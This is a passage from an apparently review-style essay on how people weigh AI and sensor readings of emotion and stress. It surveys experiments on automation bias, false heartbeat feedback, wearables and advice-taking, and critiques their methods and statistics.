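Judging photographs is very different from judging someone on a live call. *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer* (Futami, Yanase and colleagues, 2022) came somewhat closer by showing a changing score beside a video of someone talking. Japanese students watched a 30-second clip and rated the person's emotion, facial expression, and words and actions from 1 (very negative) to 10 (very positive). They then watched it again with an emotion score from 0 to 100 and repeated the ratings. The researchers told them that an AI had estimated the emotion, but they had rescaled its output to fall within a range they chose.

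In the first test, 44 students watched a politician attacking her opponents and rated her emotion at 3.2 on average before seeing any score. One group then saw scores between 0 and 10, and the other saw scores between 40 and 60. Afterwards, the second group rated her more positively than the first, but neither group's ratings had changed significantly, so the evidence that the scores influenced them is weak.

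The second test used an interview with a cheerful runner. The 36 students first rated his emotion at 8.4. Ratings then fell significantly in the group that saw scores between 40 and 60, but didn't rise significantly in the group that saw scores between 90 and 100. Futami and colleagues infer that the impression was easier to lower than to raise. But the low scores were about 30 points below the students' own view of him, while the high ones were only about 15 points above it. That difference could also explain the result.

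In the third test, 17 students watched a job interviewer with a neutral expression, then watched him again with scores between 90 and 100. Their ratings rose significantly. No comparison group watched the clip twice without a score, so the students may have given higher ratings because they warmed to him on a second viewing or guessed what the researchers hoped for.

The published statistics also make the differences between groups look more certain than they are. In the first test, 44 students answered three questions twice, giving 264 ratings. The analysis has 264 degrees of freedom for error, but that number should depend largely on how many people took part. The researchers therefore seem to have treated each rating as if it came from a different person. If a student's three ratings after the second viewing correlate at 0.6, the same correction as for handlers with many cases divides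 the test statistic by 1 + (3 − 1) × 0.6, or 2.2. The statistic then falls from 6.3 to 2.9 in the first test, below the 4.1 or so needed for significance, and from 25.7 to about 12 in the second, which is still significant. For changes within the same student, treating the ratings as independent can also hide a real effect, so the non-significant changes aren't good evidence that the scores had no influence.

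The scores were about emotion, but ratings of the person's words and actions moved in the same direction, which would matter a lot if it held up. Students may have wanted to be consistent across three similar questions in a row, or a negative score may make the same sentence sound more hostile. In that case, a handler who sees "angry" on the panel would hear anger in the caller's words and lose the independent evidence she needs to catch a wrong reading. The study's title calls the influence unconscious, but the questionnaire didn't ask whether students had noticed it.

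### When people reject a reading

People reject some readings, especially if the errors are large. In *Human-in-the-Loop Annotation for Image-Based Engagement Estimation* (Subramanya, Watanabe and colleagues, 2025), people checked a model's percentage estimates of how engaged someone was and could agree with each estimate or correct it. The model was trained on webcam recordings of people, mostly students, watching educational and recreational videos. This is only partly an emotion task, since engagement isn't purely a feeling.

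In the first round, the 33 participants mostly agreed with the model's unaltered estimates. In the second, with 29 of them, the researchers subtracted each estimate from 100, so that someone the model had rated 90% engaged appeared as 10% engaged. Participants now mostly disagreed and made large corrections, and some found the task frustrating. In the third round, the estimates were unaltered again, but the researchers told participants that the model had performed poorly in the past. Responses were split more evenly between agreement and disagreement than in the first round, and corrections were larger and more frequent.

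The second round shows that people don't accept every estimate, but it was an easy test. Subtracting each estimate from 100 produces obvious errors at the ends of the scale but hardly any in the middle, where 55% becomes 45%. The researchers also chose engagement because participants in a pilot had disagreed with the model about it less than about boredom, confusion or frustration. Nobody rated the recordings without seeing an estimate, so the high agreement in the first round could mean that the estimates influenced people or that they would have given similar ratings anyway.

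The third round can't show whether people were right to disagree more, because they were acting on false information. Collins makes this criticism of experiments that overstate an AI's accuracy, but it applies equally to one that understates it, and to the students who saw Futami and colleagues' rescaled scores. It applies less to the main faces experiment, where Glickman and Sharot told participants only that an algorithm had been "trained to perform the task", which was true.

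People may also resist a reading because of what it implies about someone. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) examined judgements about lying, which is not an emotion. Participants departed further from the AI's verdict when it was an accusation. When the AI was very confident that someone was lying, participants' ratings ended up about 40 points from its verdict if its accuracy was low, and 26 points if it was high. When it was very confident that someone was truthful, the distances were about 23 and 15 points. Much of this gap may come from a general tendency to believe others, because even when the AI was undecided, ratings were 6 to 8 points from its verdict, apparently in the trusting direction.

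It is unclear whether people treat a reading of "angry" more like an accusation or more like an ordinary description. In Futami and colleagues' second test, the less favourable scores had the larger effect, the opposite of what the deception results would suggest. A handler might dismiss a reading that a caller is lying but accept one that he is angry, because anger over a rejected claim is easy to believe and not very insulting.

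### What these tasks leave out

None of these judgements had consequences for the person judged. In the faces and dots experiments, participants could earn a bonus of £0.50 to £2 for good performance. A clinician deciding whether a patient needs help has much stronger reasons to look again, but usually has less time. The participants also weren't professionals, though this may matter less than one might hope. The pathology experts tested by Rosbach and colleagues had a mean weight of 0.51 on the 0-to-1 measure, and they relied on the AI estimate more under time pressure. But estimating tumour cells is a very different task from judging a feeling.

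The tasks also gave people little to check a reading against. In the faces experiment, the array disappeared after half a second, so participants had only their memory of it when the network's answer appeared. Following the network hardly counts as automation bias under Jovchevski and colleagues' definition, because the contrary evidence was no longer accessible. A handler can keep listening, and she may know the caller from earlier calls, whereas participants mostly judged strangers. That knowledge should help her spot some wrong readings, but people can also use context to reach the wrong conclusion, as the partners in the lottery-ticket game did.

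Experiments with photographs or recorded clips also leave out conversation. A handler who doubts the panel can ask the man whether something is wrong. She can also make a false reading come true. If she sees "angry" and becomes curt or defensive, he may well get angry, and the panel will appear to have been right. These experiments can't detect this because the person in the photograph or clip can't react.

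None of these experiments checked the judgements against what the people in the pictures felt. Glickman and Sharot based their correct answers on the proportions in which they had blended the photographs. The runner, the politician and the people in Rhue's photographs never reported their feelings to the researchers. Participants may not even have been thinking about feelings. *A Case for Moving Beyond Verbal Labeling in Facial Expression Perception Research* points out that people also agree on the emotions they see in neutral faces and in letters of the alphabet. When asked to name the emotion in a face, some participants may guess what most people would call it. Someone who switches to the AI's answer may then have changed their mind about the usual word for that expression, not about what the person felt.

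Existing methods could close this gap. The lottery-ticket players in Han and colleagues' study rated their own feelings in each clip. Researchers could show such clips to new observers, give half of the observers an AI reading, and compare how closely each group's judgments matched the players' own ratings.

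## What happens when the reading is about oneself

One might expect people to overrule a machine more readily when the reading is about themselves, because they can check it against their own feelings. Psychologists began testing a similar idea in the 1960s, using tape recordings of heartbeats.

### False heartbeats

In 1966 the psychologist Stuart Valins showed 60 male students photographs of half-naked women while playing recorded sounds that some of the students believed were their own heartbeats. Those students rated the pictures highest when the beat sped up, lower when it slowed down and lowest when it stayed steady. The same sounds had almost no effect on students who thought they were noise. *Physiological feedback technology for real-time emotion regulation* (Sun, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reviews this study and 24 others like it. According to *Behavioral and Physiological Effects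 of False Heart Rate Feedback* (1972), Valins claimed that believing your heartbeat is changing is enough to affect your behaviour, whether or not it is.

Later experiments mostly confirmed that a faster beat raises ratings. Compared with a steady beat, a slowing one raised ratings in some experiments and lowered them in others, but the differences were not significant. The effect also extends to unpleasant feelings. Parkinson and Colgan, in *False autonomic feedback*, showed people pictures of animals while playing a tone that supposedly tracked their skin conductance. When the pitch rose, people generally found pleasant animals more pleasant and unpleasant ones more unpleasant. They seem to have taken the kind of feeling from the picture and its strength from the tone.

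Some results fit Valins's explanation badly. Sun and colleagues reported that, for the unpleasant animals, the effect was significant only among people who thought the tone was meaningless and had been told to ignore it. In another experiment, sounds described as irrelevant shifted men's ratings of *Playboy* pictures about as much as supposed heartbeats did. *False physiological feedback and emotion* (Beck, Elliott and colleagues, 1988) tested whether participants were simply giving the answers they thought the experimenter wanted. It used 17 combinations of instructions, pictures and feedback, some with tourist scenes instead of people and some with eyeblinks instead of heartbeats. The usual effect appeared in many of them.

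Ratings of photographs may also be easier to shift than real fears. In a study by Borkovec and Glasgow, people heard heartbeats suggesting that pictures of snakes left them calm, and were then less afraid of a live snake than people who thought the sounds were noise. But *Cognitive desensitization and avoidance behavior*, which partly repeated an earlier snake experiment by Valins and Ray, found no significant differences between groups on any measure of fear. Sun and colleagues rated only four of the 25 studies they reviewed as good quality, and most of the 25 had no group without feedback.

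### A pulse on the wrist

Costa and colleagues put a false heartbeat into a wearable device called EmotionCheck. In their 2016 experiment, which Sun and colleagues also review, 67 students had to give a presentation. One group felt no vibration, and another felt their real heart rate on the wrist. A third group felt a steady 60 beats per minute and were told it was their heart rate. A fourth felt the same vibration with no explanation. The third group was less anxious than the first two, but the unexplained vibration did not keep anxiety down. The students' beliefs about the vibration therefore seem to have mattered, although each group had only about 17 people.

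A later smartwatch system, *BoostMeUp*, simulated a slower or faster heartbeat while 72 people took maths tests under pressure. The slow pulse reduced anxiety and improved scores. It also increased heart rate variability (the variation in time between beats), which tends to fall under stress. The fast pulse had the opposite effects.

A slow pulse may keep people calmer even when they don't believe it is their own. PsyPost, a psychology news site, describes an experiment in which two groups of 25 people prepared a speech while wearing a wristband called doppel, which they thought was monitoring their blood pressure. In one group, the band vibrated more slowly than each person's resting heart rate, and anxiety and physiological arousal rose less than in the other group. This seems to conflict with the result for EmotionCheck's unexplained vibration. One possible reason is that doppel's rhythm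 was set 20% below each person's heart rate, whereas EmotionCheck's 60 beats per minute is slow for some people and close to normal for others.

None of these devices names an emotion. The wearer feels a slow pulse and may conclude that she is calm, whereas an emotion reading gives her that conclusion.

### "Alert and engaged" or "stressed"

Hollis and colleagues studied readings that do name a state in *On Being Told How We Feel* (2018). Their initial survey of 188 people found strong interest in automatic stress and emotion tracking. Many respondents expected such a system to measure their emotional experiences objectively.

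In the doctoral dissertation *On Being ‘Fitter, Happier, and More Productive’*, Hollis (2018) asked respondents to choose up to three kinds of personal data they would like a device to collect, and a main reason for each. Of those who chose calories burned, 63% wanted to reach a goal or improve. Of those who chose emotions, 63% mainly wanted to understand themselves or to see how their emotions related to other things. One respondent wrote: "Sometimes i cannot tell even my own emotions". Someone who buys a tracker for that reason is unlikely to overrule its readings often.

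In the experiment, 64 people received feedback based on their skin conductance, which rises as the skin sweats. The researchers said the feedback showed that a person was "alert and engaged", said it showed that they were "stressed", or gave it no emotional meaning. Sweating increases with many kinds of arousal, so either description could sound right. The descriptions significantly changed the emotions people perceived in themselves.

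The paper's abstract does not give the size of the shift. If each description went to a separate group of about 21 people, a simple comparison of two groups would be significant only if they differed by at least 0.6 standard deviations. So the observed shift was probably not tiny, but small experiments that reach significance often overestimate the true effect.

The researchers chose the description, so the word "stressed" carried no information about the wearer and deserved no weight. The participants had no way of knowing this.

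Participants reported strategies for testing the system but still deferred to it. These tests can easily mislead them. Suppose a wearer thinks about an unpaid bill and sees the signal climb. She has learned that the sensor responds to her, but not that "stressed" is the right word for what she feels, because the signal might also have climbed if she had thought about a party.

Some participants overrode their own judgement because they believed the system had information about their emotions that they lacked. They were partly right, because the sensor detects changes in sweating that people may not notice. But the wearer usually has more evidence about whether the sweating comes from stress or excitement than the sensor provides.

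In the dissertation's own first experiment, participants took a difficult timed test while feeling wrist vibrations that they believed showed stress. This time Hollis kept the meaning of the signal the same and varied the system's stated purpose. Some participants read that it was meant to reduce stress, others that it was meant to give them accurate knowledge of themselves. The stated purpose made no significant difference to their well-being. People's feelings may therefore depend more on what they think a signal means than on what they think it is for, although the two experiments measured different things.

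### Information or a change of state

There are two main explanations for why people who see "stressed" report more stress. The first is that they use the reading to interpret an ambiguous bodily state. A racing heart can mean excitement or dread, and a person who isn't sure which may accept the label. The second is that the reading itself causes stress. A person sees "stressed", starts to worry, and is stressed by the time she reports how she feels.

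The first explanation is plausible partly because people sense their own bodies poorly. In *Effects of the Presentation of False Heart-Rate Feedback* (1999), 60 men tried to count their heartbeats after seeing fast, slow or no heart-rate feedback. Those who had seen slow feedback did worse than the others. The feedback didn't affect performance on a second kind of heartbeat test. People counting their heartbeats may partly be guessing from what they believe their heart rate is.

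van Dijk, Westerink and colleagues (2015), in *In Sync*, tested whether a display changes how people report their own stress. They had 74 people do 20 one-minute tasks, such as repeatedly subtracting 17 from 1149 or watching a video of a beach. Two groups saw the same kind of live graph of their heart rate, but the researchers told one group that it showed their heart rate and the other that it showed their stress. A third group saw no graph. With either graph, people's ratings of their stress followed their heart rate more closely. Their average stress did not change significantly, which is evidence against a general change of state.

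The display may have made people more aware of their bodies, or they may have trusted it over their own experience. Van Dijk and colleagues suggest using false heart-rate feedback to find out which. If people defer to the display, their ratings should follow the false signal. If it only makes them more aware of their bodies, their ratings should follow their real heart rate or not change at all.

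Other measurements would help to separate information from a change of state:

| What to measure | If the reading only informs | If the reading changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, skin conductance or stress hormones after the reading | No change | Some of them change |
| Performance on a demanding task | No change | Better or worse |
| Ratings of a feeling that had ended before the reading appeared | Shift towards the reading | Little or no shift |
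| Ratings just after people learn that the reading was false | Return to normal at once | Return to normal gradually |

No single measure would settle the question. Someone's mood may change without affecting their heart rate, and a new mood can affect how they remember an earlier one. Skin conductance alone would also be a poor test of Hollis and colleagues' experiment, because it can rise with both stress and engagement.

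Existing studies provide evidence for both explanations. With *BoostMeUp*, heart rate variability and maths scores changed along with anxiety, which suggests that people's state changed. But Sun and colleagues describe an experiment by Thornton and Hagan in which people found pictures of skin disease more unpleasant when they heard an accelerating heartbeat, though their real heart rates did not differ significantly. That looks more like an effect of information, or of a wish to give the expected answer.

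An experiment by Rohrmann and colleagues, in the same review, used spoken comments instead of sounds. Before a speech, the experimenters told some of the 60 men that they were physiologically calm and others that they were aroused and nervous. The first group reported the least anxiety and the second the most. A third group, which heard no comment, fell between them. This result is uncertain because the p-value was 0.07. Heart rate changed most in the men who were told they were calm. If it rose, as one would expect before a speech, the comment made them report feeling calmer without calming their bodies.

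A false reading can also affect the body in an unexpected direction. Parrotta, Bach and colleagues (2026), in *Exposure to false cardiac feedback alters pain perception and anticipatory cardiac frequency*, played 34 people a heartbeat for a minute before giving them an electric shock. People rated the same shock 0.57 standard deviations more painful when the beat was faster than their own than when it was slower. When they heard the faster beat, their real hearts slowed down, as hearts normally do when people expect a threat. In a second group, a tone unrelated to the heart had much weaker effects. The false heartbeat seems to have changed both how people judged the pain and how their bodies prepared for it. The experiment did not test emotion readings, but it shows why researchers should measure the body as well as ask people what they feel.

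Even an accurate display may be bad for some wearers. In van Dijk and colleagues' experiment, people who tend to find bodily signs of anxiety frightening reported more stress than others, but only in the group that believed the graph showed stress. Hollis cites a study of MoodWings, a wearable that responds to its wearer's stress in real time. In that study, people who received the feedback reported more stress than people who did not.

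A reading can also help by prompting someone to act. *Examining the effect of a wearable, anxiety detection technology* describes a pilot trial of the Anxiety Meter, which alerts autistic children to signs of their own anxiety so that they can reduce it. Children who used it were more likely to start a calming strategy during a stressful task, and their heart rates rose less than those of a comparison group. The researchers suggest that awareness of anxiety and deep breathing worked together.

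Under both explanations, a system can look more accurate when people see its readings before they report their feelings. This is why Howell and colleagues' web form asked for people's own answers first. Seeing Van Dijk and colleagues' graph made people's reported stress agree better with their heart rate, although every group used the same heart-rate sensor. The same could happen when a company tests a stress-tracking wristband while wearers can see their scores.

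### What people believe the systems can know

People disagree about whether a machine can know what they feel. Grill and Andalibi (2022), in *Attitudes and Folk Theories of Data Subjects on Transparency and Accuracy*, interviewed social media users about software that infers emotions from what people post. Some thought the software must be accurate because they believed AI is inherently accurate. Others doubted that any technology could detect a person's inner emotions, or pointed out that people perform emotions for others and that the meaning of an emotion depends on the situation.

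Many participants were uncomfortable with the idea of accurate readings, and some saw them as a threat to their agency and personal growth. They wanted platforms to leave them some privacy and ambiguity. A person can therefore think a system is accurate without welcoming it. Some also wanted to know how these systems worked and how companies used them, so that they could challenge claims of accuracy. The interviews show the range of these beliefs but not how common each one is, or whether a person who doubts such a system would ignore its reading of them.

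Other studies have found both deference and resistance. Grill and Andalibi cite research in which some people began to doubt their own view of their personality when an algorithm disagreed with it. They also cite a study of emotion recognition in education, in which students questioned the system's accuracy unprompted. People may also be more likely to accept a reading that flatters them. People in one study preferred incorrect assessments that were flattering, and Hollis reports that users of self-tracking systems were sceptical of results that reflected badly on them. A man who wants to think of himself as calm might reject a reading of "stressed" even when it is right.

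The same person can both check a score against how they feel and be upset by it. *The More You Give the Wearable, the More It Gives You* reports interviews with regular exercisers whose devices rate how ready or recovered they are. One looked at a readiness score of 80 and asked herself whether she felt like an 80. Another had become "a little bit obsessed" with his morning recovery score and immediately felt bad when it was low. His reaction shows that a score can affect someone's mood even when it rates physical condition, not emotion.

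The recent experiments described here provide little evidence about devices that tell people what they feel. In *Exploring the Emotional Effects of Enhanced Interoception via Heartbeat-Synchronized Haptic Feedback*, Kim, Whitmore and colleagues (2025) showed 30 people frightening and amusing film clips while a wristband vibrated with their real heartbeat, vibrated with a sham one or stayed still. The real heartbeat appeared to reduce emotional disturbance during the frightening clips, but the effect was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. As with Parrotta and colleagues' false heartbeat, people had to decide for themselves what they were feeling.

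None of these experiments tested a chatbot. Rohrmann and colleagues' spoken comments come closest to a chatbot's remark such as "you sound anxious", but they supposedly described a physiological measurement, whereas a chatbot may have only the user's words to go on. Users might trust it less for that reason, or more because it can suggest a cause for the feeling as well as name it. An experiment could have users rate their mood before and after a chatbot either names their feeling or only asks how they feel, with half assigned at random to each.

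## What makes people give a machine's judgement more or less weight

People often say that machines can't judge feelings but follow a machine's judgement anyway. Some of the social media users Grill and Andalibi interviewed doubted that any technology could detect a person's inner emotions. Yet in Glickman and Sharot's experiment with sad and happy faces, people switched to a conflicting answer more than twice as often when they believed it came from an AI. Research on advice in general shows the same apparent contradiction.

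Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) found that people became less willing to rely on an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it did better than humans overall. Algorithm appreciation is the opposite, and Logg and colleagues (2019) found it in several kinds of estimate. Rosbach and colleagues put the mean weight of advice in that research at about 0.45, compared with the 0.3 or so that people usually give to advice. Castelo and colleagues (2019) found that people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective, and that making the same task seem more objective can raise that trust. If this holds for emotions, an AI reading such as "angry, 82%" may gain weight simply because it looks like a measurement.

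These findings conflict less than they seem to, partly because people's opinions of machines in general poorly predict how they use a particular output. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, had 1,339 working teachers in Greece grade one exercise each. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were right. The exercise already had a mark of 5 out of 10, supposedly from a colleague or an AI grader. About half of the teachers graded work that deserved an 8 and the rest graded work that deserved a 2, so the existing mark was either too harsh or too generous.

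When the mark was too harsh, the teachers' own grades were on average 1.38 points from the correct one if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.58 points if they thought an AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the AI label increased this error by 0.30 points, or 22%. When the mark was too generous, the label made no significant difference. The same teachers were mostly against AI grading, but "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant", Megalokonomou remarks in Dolan's *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (2026). On a scale from −5 to 5, the teachers rated their willingness to let AI grade at −1.03 and its ethical acceptability at −1.33.

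The teachers may have been consistent, since someone can object to machines taking over grading and still think a machine's 5 is worth considering. Goulas and colleagues suggest that harshness made the AI look competent, but this fits badly with the teachers' ratings, which put the AI's ability below the human grader's in both versions.

Results also depend on whose judgement the researchers compare with the machine's. Someone who prefers her own judgement to an AI's may still prefer the AI's to a stranger's. Suppose a handler gives a colleague's opinion a weight of 0.3 and the panel's reading a weight of 0.5. That is algorithm appreciation, but it is automation bias only if the panel's reading deserves a weight below 0.5.

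Finally, people can only lose trust in a machine over its mistakes if they notice them. In one experiment by Bogert and colleagues, people estimated the size of crowds in photographs. Half of the advice they were given was twice the true number, which is an easy error to notice. Bad advice got about 0.11 less weight than good advice when it supposedly came from other people, and over 0.14 less when it supposedly came from an algorithm.

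Subtler mistakes may do less damage to trust. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment that Bengio and colleagues single out, in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly taken from companies' tables of greenhouse gas emissions. The first three figures were all correct for some participants and all wrong for others, but this made no meaningful difference to how they treated the next seven, possibly because many who saw the wrong figures never noticed the errors. A call handler is in a similar position, since she seldom learns what a caller really felt.

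### Difficult and subjective tasks

People rely more on advice when a task is hard, whether the advice comes from an algorithm or from other people. Bogert and colleagues ran three crowd-counting experiments with 1,500 people in all. They told participants that the advice came from either an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or the average guess of 5,000 people. In the first experiment, people looking at easy photographs gave advice about 0.11 more weight when it was labelled as the algorithm's. When the photographs were hard, they gave the crowd's advice 0.13 more weight than on easy ones, and the algorithm's about 0.17 more. The algorithm's advice gained more weight than the crowd's in all three experiments, but the difference, 0.04 in the first, is small beside the effect of difficulty itself. Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had found either no such difference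 or the reverse.

People are sometimes right to rely more on advice in hard cases. The handler whose own ratings are typically off by 20 points should give a panel with a typical error of 10 a weight of 0.8. If a bad phone line raises her error to 30 and leaves the panel's at 10, the right weight rises to 0.9. But the bad line will probably affect the panel too, and if the panel's error also rises to 30, the right weight is only 0.5. In the first two crowd-counting experiments, the advice was always the true number, so following it more closely on hard photographs could only help. A handler who relies more on the panel whenever she finds a caller hard to read is assuming that the software finds the caller easier to read than she does.

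Evidence on subjective tasks is less consistent. In *Advice-Taking for Objective Face Age Estimates Relative to Subjective Face Trustworthiness Estimates*, Phillips, Weidemann and colleagues (2025) asked 177 people to judge the age and the trustworthiness of the same 24 faces. The advice was the average rating from earlier participants, though the judges were not told this. They gave the advice a weight of 0.54 for age and 0.39 for trustworthiness. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a meta-analysis of 129 data sets had found that people gave advice more weight in subjective tasks. Most studies in that analysis tested only one kind of task, so other differences between the studies may have affected the comparison.

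People may have had good reason to give less weight to advice about trustworthiness. Their first estimates of age agreed closely, but their first estimates of trustworthiness hardly agreed, and a stranger's opinion is less useful when opinions vary that much. People gave advice about age more weight when it was further from their own estimates, but they gave advice about trustworthiness less weight when it was further away, as if a large disagreement were a difference of taste.

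Emotion doesn't fit neatly into either category. Whether the caller is angry is a matter of fact, as someone's age is, but the handler can't look it up. She may treat the panel as a measuring device or as one more opinion, and how the vendor presents the reading could easily influence which.

### Experience, confidence and attitudes to AI

In the pathology experiment, the more experienced experts relied less on the AI. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under 5 years of experience to over 15. Reliance fell by 0.06 per band on the 0-to-1 measure, for a predicted difference of 0.18 between the least and most experienced. Only two of the 28 experts were in the lowest band, so the estimate for that band is rough. Dratsch and colleagues found a similar pattern among radiologists.

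The pathology experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, while those who were more confident when they could see its estimate relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling confident while using AI may increase dependence on it, but accepting the AI's answer could also make people more confident, because it then agrees with theirs.

People who are overconfident in their own judgement can give a system's judgement too little weight. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people who checked facts online responded too little to an AI's predictions, mostly because they overestimated how precise their own information was. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. A handler could make both mistakes on the same call if she listened less carefully and then trusted her own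 impression over the panel's reading.

Knowledge of AI might help people give its judgement the right weight. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public from nine countries. The public sample came from *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the aircraft study that supplied nearly half of the participants in Romeo and Conti's review. Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge from the wings and tail whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

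In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9% of all trials and the public did so in 9.0%. Those totals include trials where the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice only, Kahn and colleagues estimate rates of 8.3% for the cadets and 18.2% for the public, after adjusting for other differences between the two groups.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public were about equally averse to the AI, rejecting correct advice in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials. This result is doubtful. Their analysis covers 1,592 trials for the public, which is about the number of all easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice agreed with the person's first answer. If the count includes those rounds, many people who supposedly rejected correct advice had already given the right answer and had nothing to change.

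The cadets' greater knowledge of AI may not explain why they followed fewer wrong recommendations than the public. In the combined sample, people with more AI knowledge and experience were not significantly less likely to follow wrong advice once the analysis controlled for whether they were cadets. The cadets also identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in the practice rounds, compared with 52% for the public. They took part in 2025, while the public took part in 2022, when far fewer people had used a chatbot.

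The cadets' response to information about the adviser's quality may matter more for a call centre. They switched in 8.5% of trials when told the adviser had been extensively tested, and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases. So at least some people give advice more weight when told its source is well tested.

Attitudes to AI also affected how people checked emissions figures. Beck and colleagues had measured the attitudes of 1,230 of their participants a week earlier. The more sceptical half caught more of the AI's errors and were more accurate overall, but they also rejected more correct figures. Scepticism improved accuracy partly because four of the seven figures that counted were wrong. For example, if sceptics catch 10 percentage points more of the errors and reject 5 points more of the correct figures, they will be about 3.6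 points more accurate than everyone else when four figures in seven are wrong, but about 4 points less accurate when one in twenty is wrong. A manager who picked AI sceptics to check a system that is usually right might therefore get worse results.

### Time pressure and workload

Rosbach and colleagues gave their experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. With the countdown, mean reliance on the AI rose from 0.48 to 0.54. Experts replaced a correct assessment with a wrong one after bad advice equally often in both conditions (19 out of 280 times in each). In those cases, their final estimates were further from the truth under time pressure (27.8 percentage points on average, compared with 19.4). Rosbach and colleagues conclude that time pressure makes automation bias more severe, but a difference this size could easily be due to chance, because there were only 19 cases in each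 condition and the errors varied widely.

The experts may have been right to rely more on the software under time pressure. When they worked without AI, the countdown raised their average error from 13.6 to 15.3 points, but it didn't affect the software's predictions. If the software deserved a weight of 0.48 without time pressure, the formula for independent errors gives it about 0.54 with time pressure, which matches the experts' measured reliance. The match is partly luck, since the reliance measure isn't quite a weight and the experts' errors may not have been independent of the software's. But it shows that people who rely more on a machine when they are rushed may be responding sensibly to their own larger errors.

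Other researchers have found that people rely less on automation when time is short, but Rosbach and colleagues point out that pressure in a real clinic comes from the number of cases, not a countdown. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) cites research in which people depended more on AI when they had more variables to consider. A handler who has to follow a caller's story, look up the caller's policy and type notes has less attention left for the caller's tone of voice, and so will be more tempted to rely on an AI reading of it.

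The effort needed to correct a system also affects how often people correct it. Some of Beck and colleagues' participants only had to mark a figure as wrong, while others also had to type in the right one. Those who had to type made fewer corrections and missed more errors, but they also changed fewer correct figures, and their overall accuracy was no worse (68%, compared with 66%). An extra step seems to make people less likely to change anything, and whether that does harm depends on how often the system is wrong and which mistakes are more serious.

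### The objection that participants don't care

Sceptics can argue that automation bias is largely a product of laboratory experiments. People who do small online jobs for a few pounds want to finish quickly, and accepting the machine's answer is the quickest way. Ziadeh and Knoche's survey supports this view. Among studies of AI systems that help people analyse data, they count nine that found automation bias and four that didn't. Five of those that found it used crowdworkers on tasks in which they had no stake, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. Two used people with relevant training on tasks that weren't part of their work. Three with experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence, and all four studies that found no bias also tested experts on realistic tasks.

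The survey covers few studies, and this breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. More importantly, experts and crowdworkers differ in both what they know and how much they care. To test motivation separately from knowledge, Beck and colleagues offered half of their participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing among the most accurate 10%. The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy. But it was worth only about 7.5 pence to someone with an average chance of winning it, so a larger incentive might still help.

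The kinds of error that people missed are better evidence against the objection. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors when spotting them required understanding the rules for emissions data. Participants who didn't care would have missed many of the easy errors too. Most of these people were checking, but they couldn't recognise some of the mistakes. People may likewise struggle to recognise a wrong emotion reading, because nothing on the screen shows whether a raised voice means anger.

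The Greek teachers are harder for the sceptics to explain, because they were professionals doing a familiar task with the correct answers marked in front of them. The suggested mark was 3 points too low, and they corrected only about half of the error, whoever had supposedly given the mark. No group graded without a suggested mark, so we can't rule out that some teachers would have given less than 8 anyway. There was also little at stake, since no real student received the grade and the teachers' reward was a €0.50 donation to charity. The experiment shows that expertise doesn't guarantee that people will correct a machine, though teachers might correct more if the grade affected a real pupil.

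Experts can also give a machine's judgement too little weight. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists did this with AI predictions, which did not improve their performance on average. The radiologists also showed correlation neglect, meaning they treated the AI's predictions as more independent of their own information than they were. A person can therefore underuse a system in general and still be too reassured when it agrees with them.

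In their research on public-sector decisions, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022) describe another alternative to general deference, selective adherence, in which people follow an algorithm's advice when it fits what they already believe, including stereotypes about a group. The study of teachers' contracts in Romeo and Conti's review shows the same pattern.

Selective adherence can be hard to detect from an average. Suppose a handler gives a reading of "angry" a weight of 0.8 for callers from a group she thinks of as aggressive, and 0.2 for everyone else. If the two groups call equally often, her average weight is 0.5, which might be what the readings deserve. But false readings of "angry" would mostly harm the first group, and the harm would be greater if the system already misreads that group.

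Experiments with crowdworkers probably exaggerate how often professionals follow wrong outputs in their own field. But unmotivated participants don't fully explain the bias, because radiologists, pathologists and teachers have all abandoned correct answers because of wrong outputs. Though a professional, a call handler may be similar to the crowdworkers, since she handles many routine calls and a single misreading has little effect on her. She also rarely finds out whether she judged a caller's feelings correctly, so experience may not improve her judgement the way it improves a pathologist's.

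### Which factors researchers have tested on emotion tasks

Glickman and Sharot used an emotion task to test the effect of the AI label, and Subramanya and colleagues varied what people were told about a model's track record. Rhue found weaker anchoring on easily recognised emotions, which fits the evidence on task difficulty. None of these experiments varied expertise, knowledge of AI, time pressure or pay. The mental health study in Romeo and Conti's review was about diagnoses, not readings of emotion.

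*Acceptance of AI for delegating emotional intelligence* (Leyer, Aysolmaz and Iren, 2021) tested whether people would hand the whole task of reading emotions to a machine. In the experiment, 199 crowdworkers imagined that they worked for a small consultancy and were about to give an important presentation to the board of a possible client. They could have a helper watch the board members' faces and gestures and adjust the slides to their emotions during the talk. The helper was a colleague for 104 participants and an AI system in a box for the other 95.

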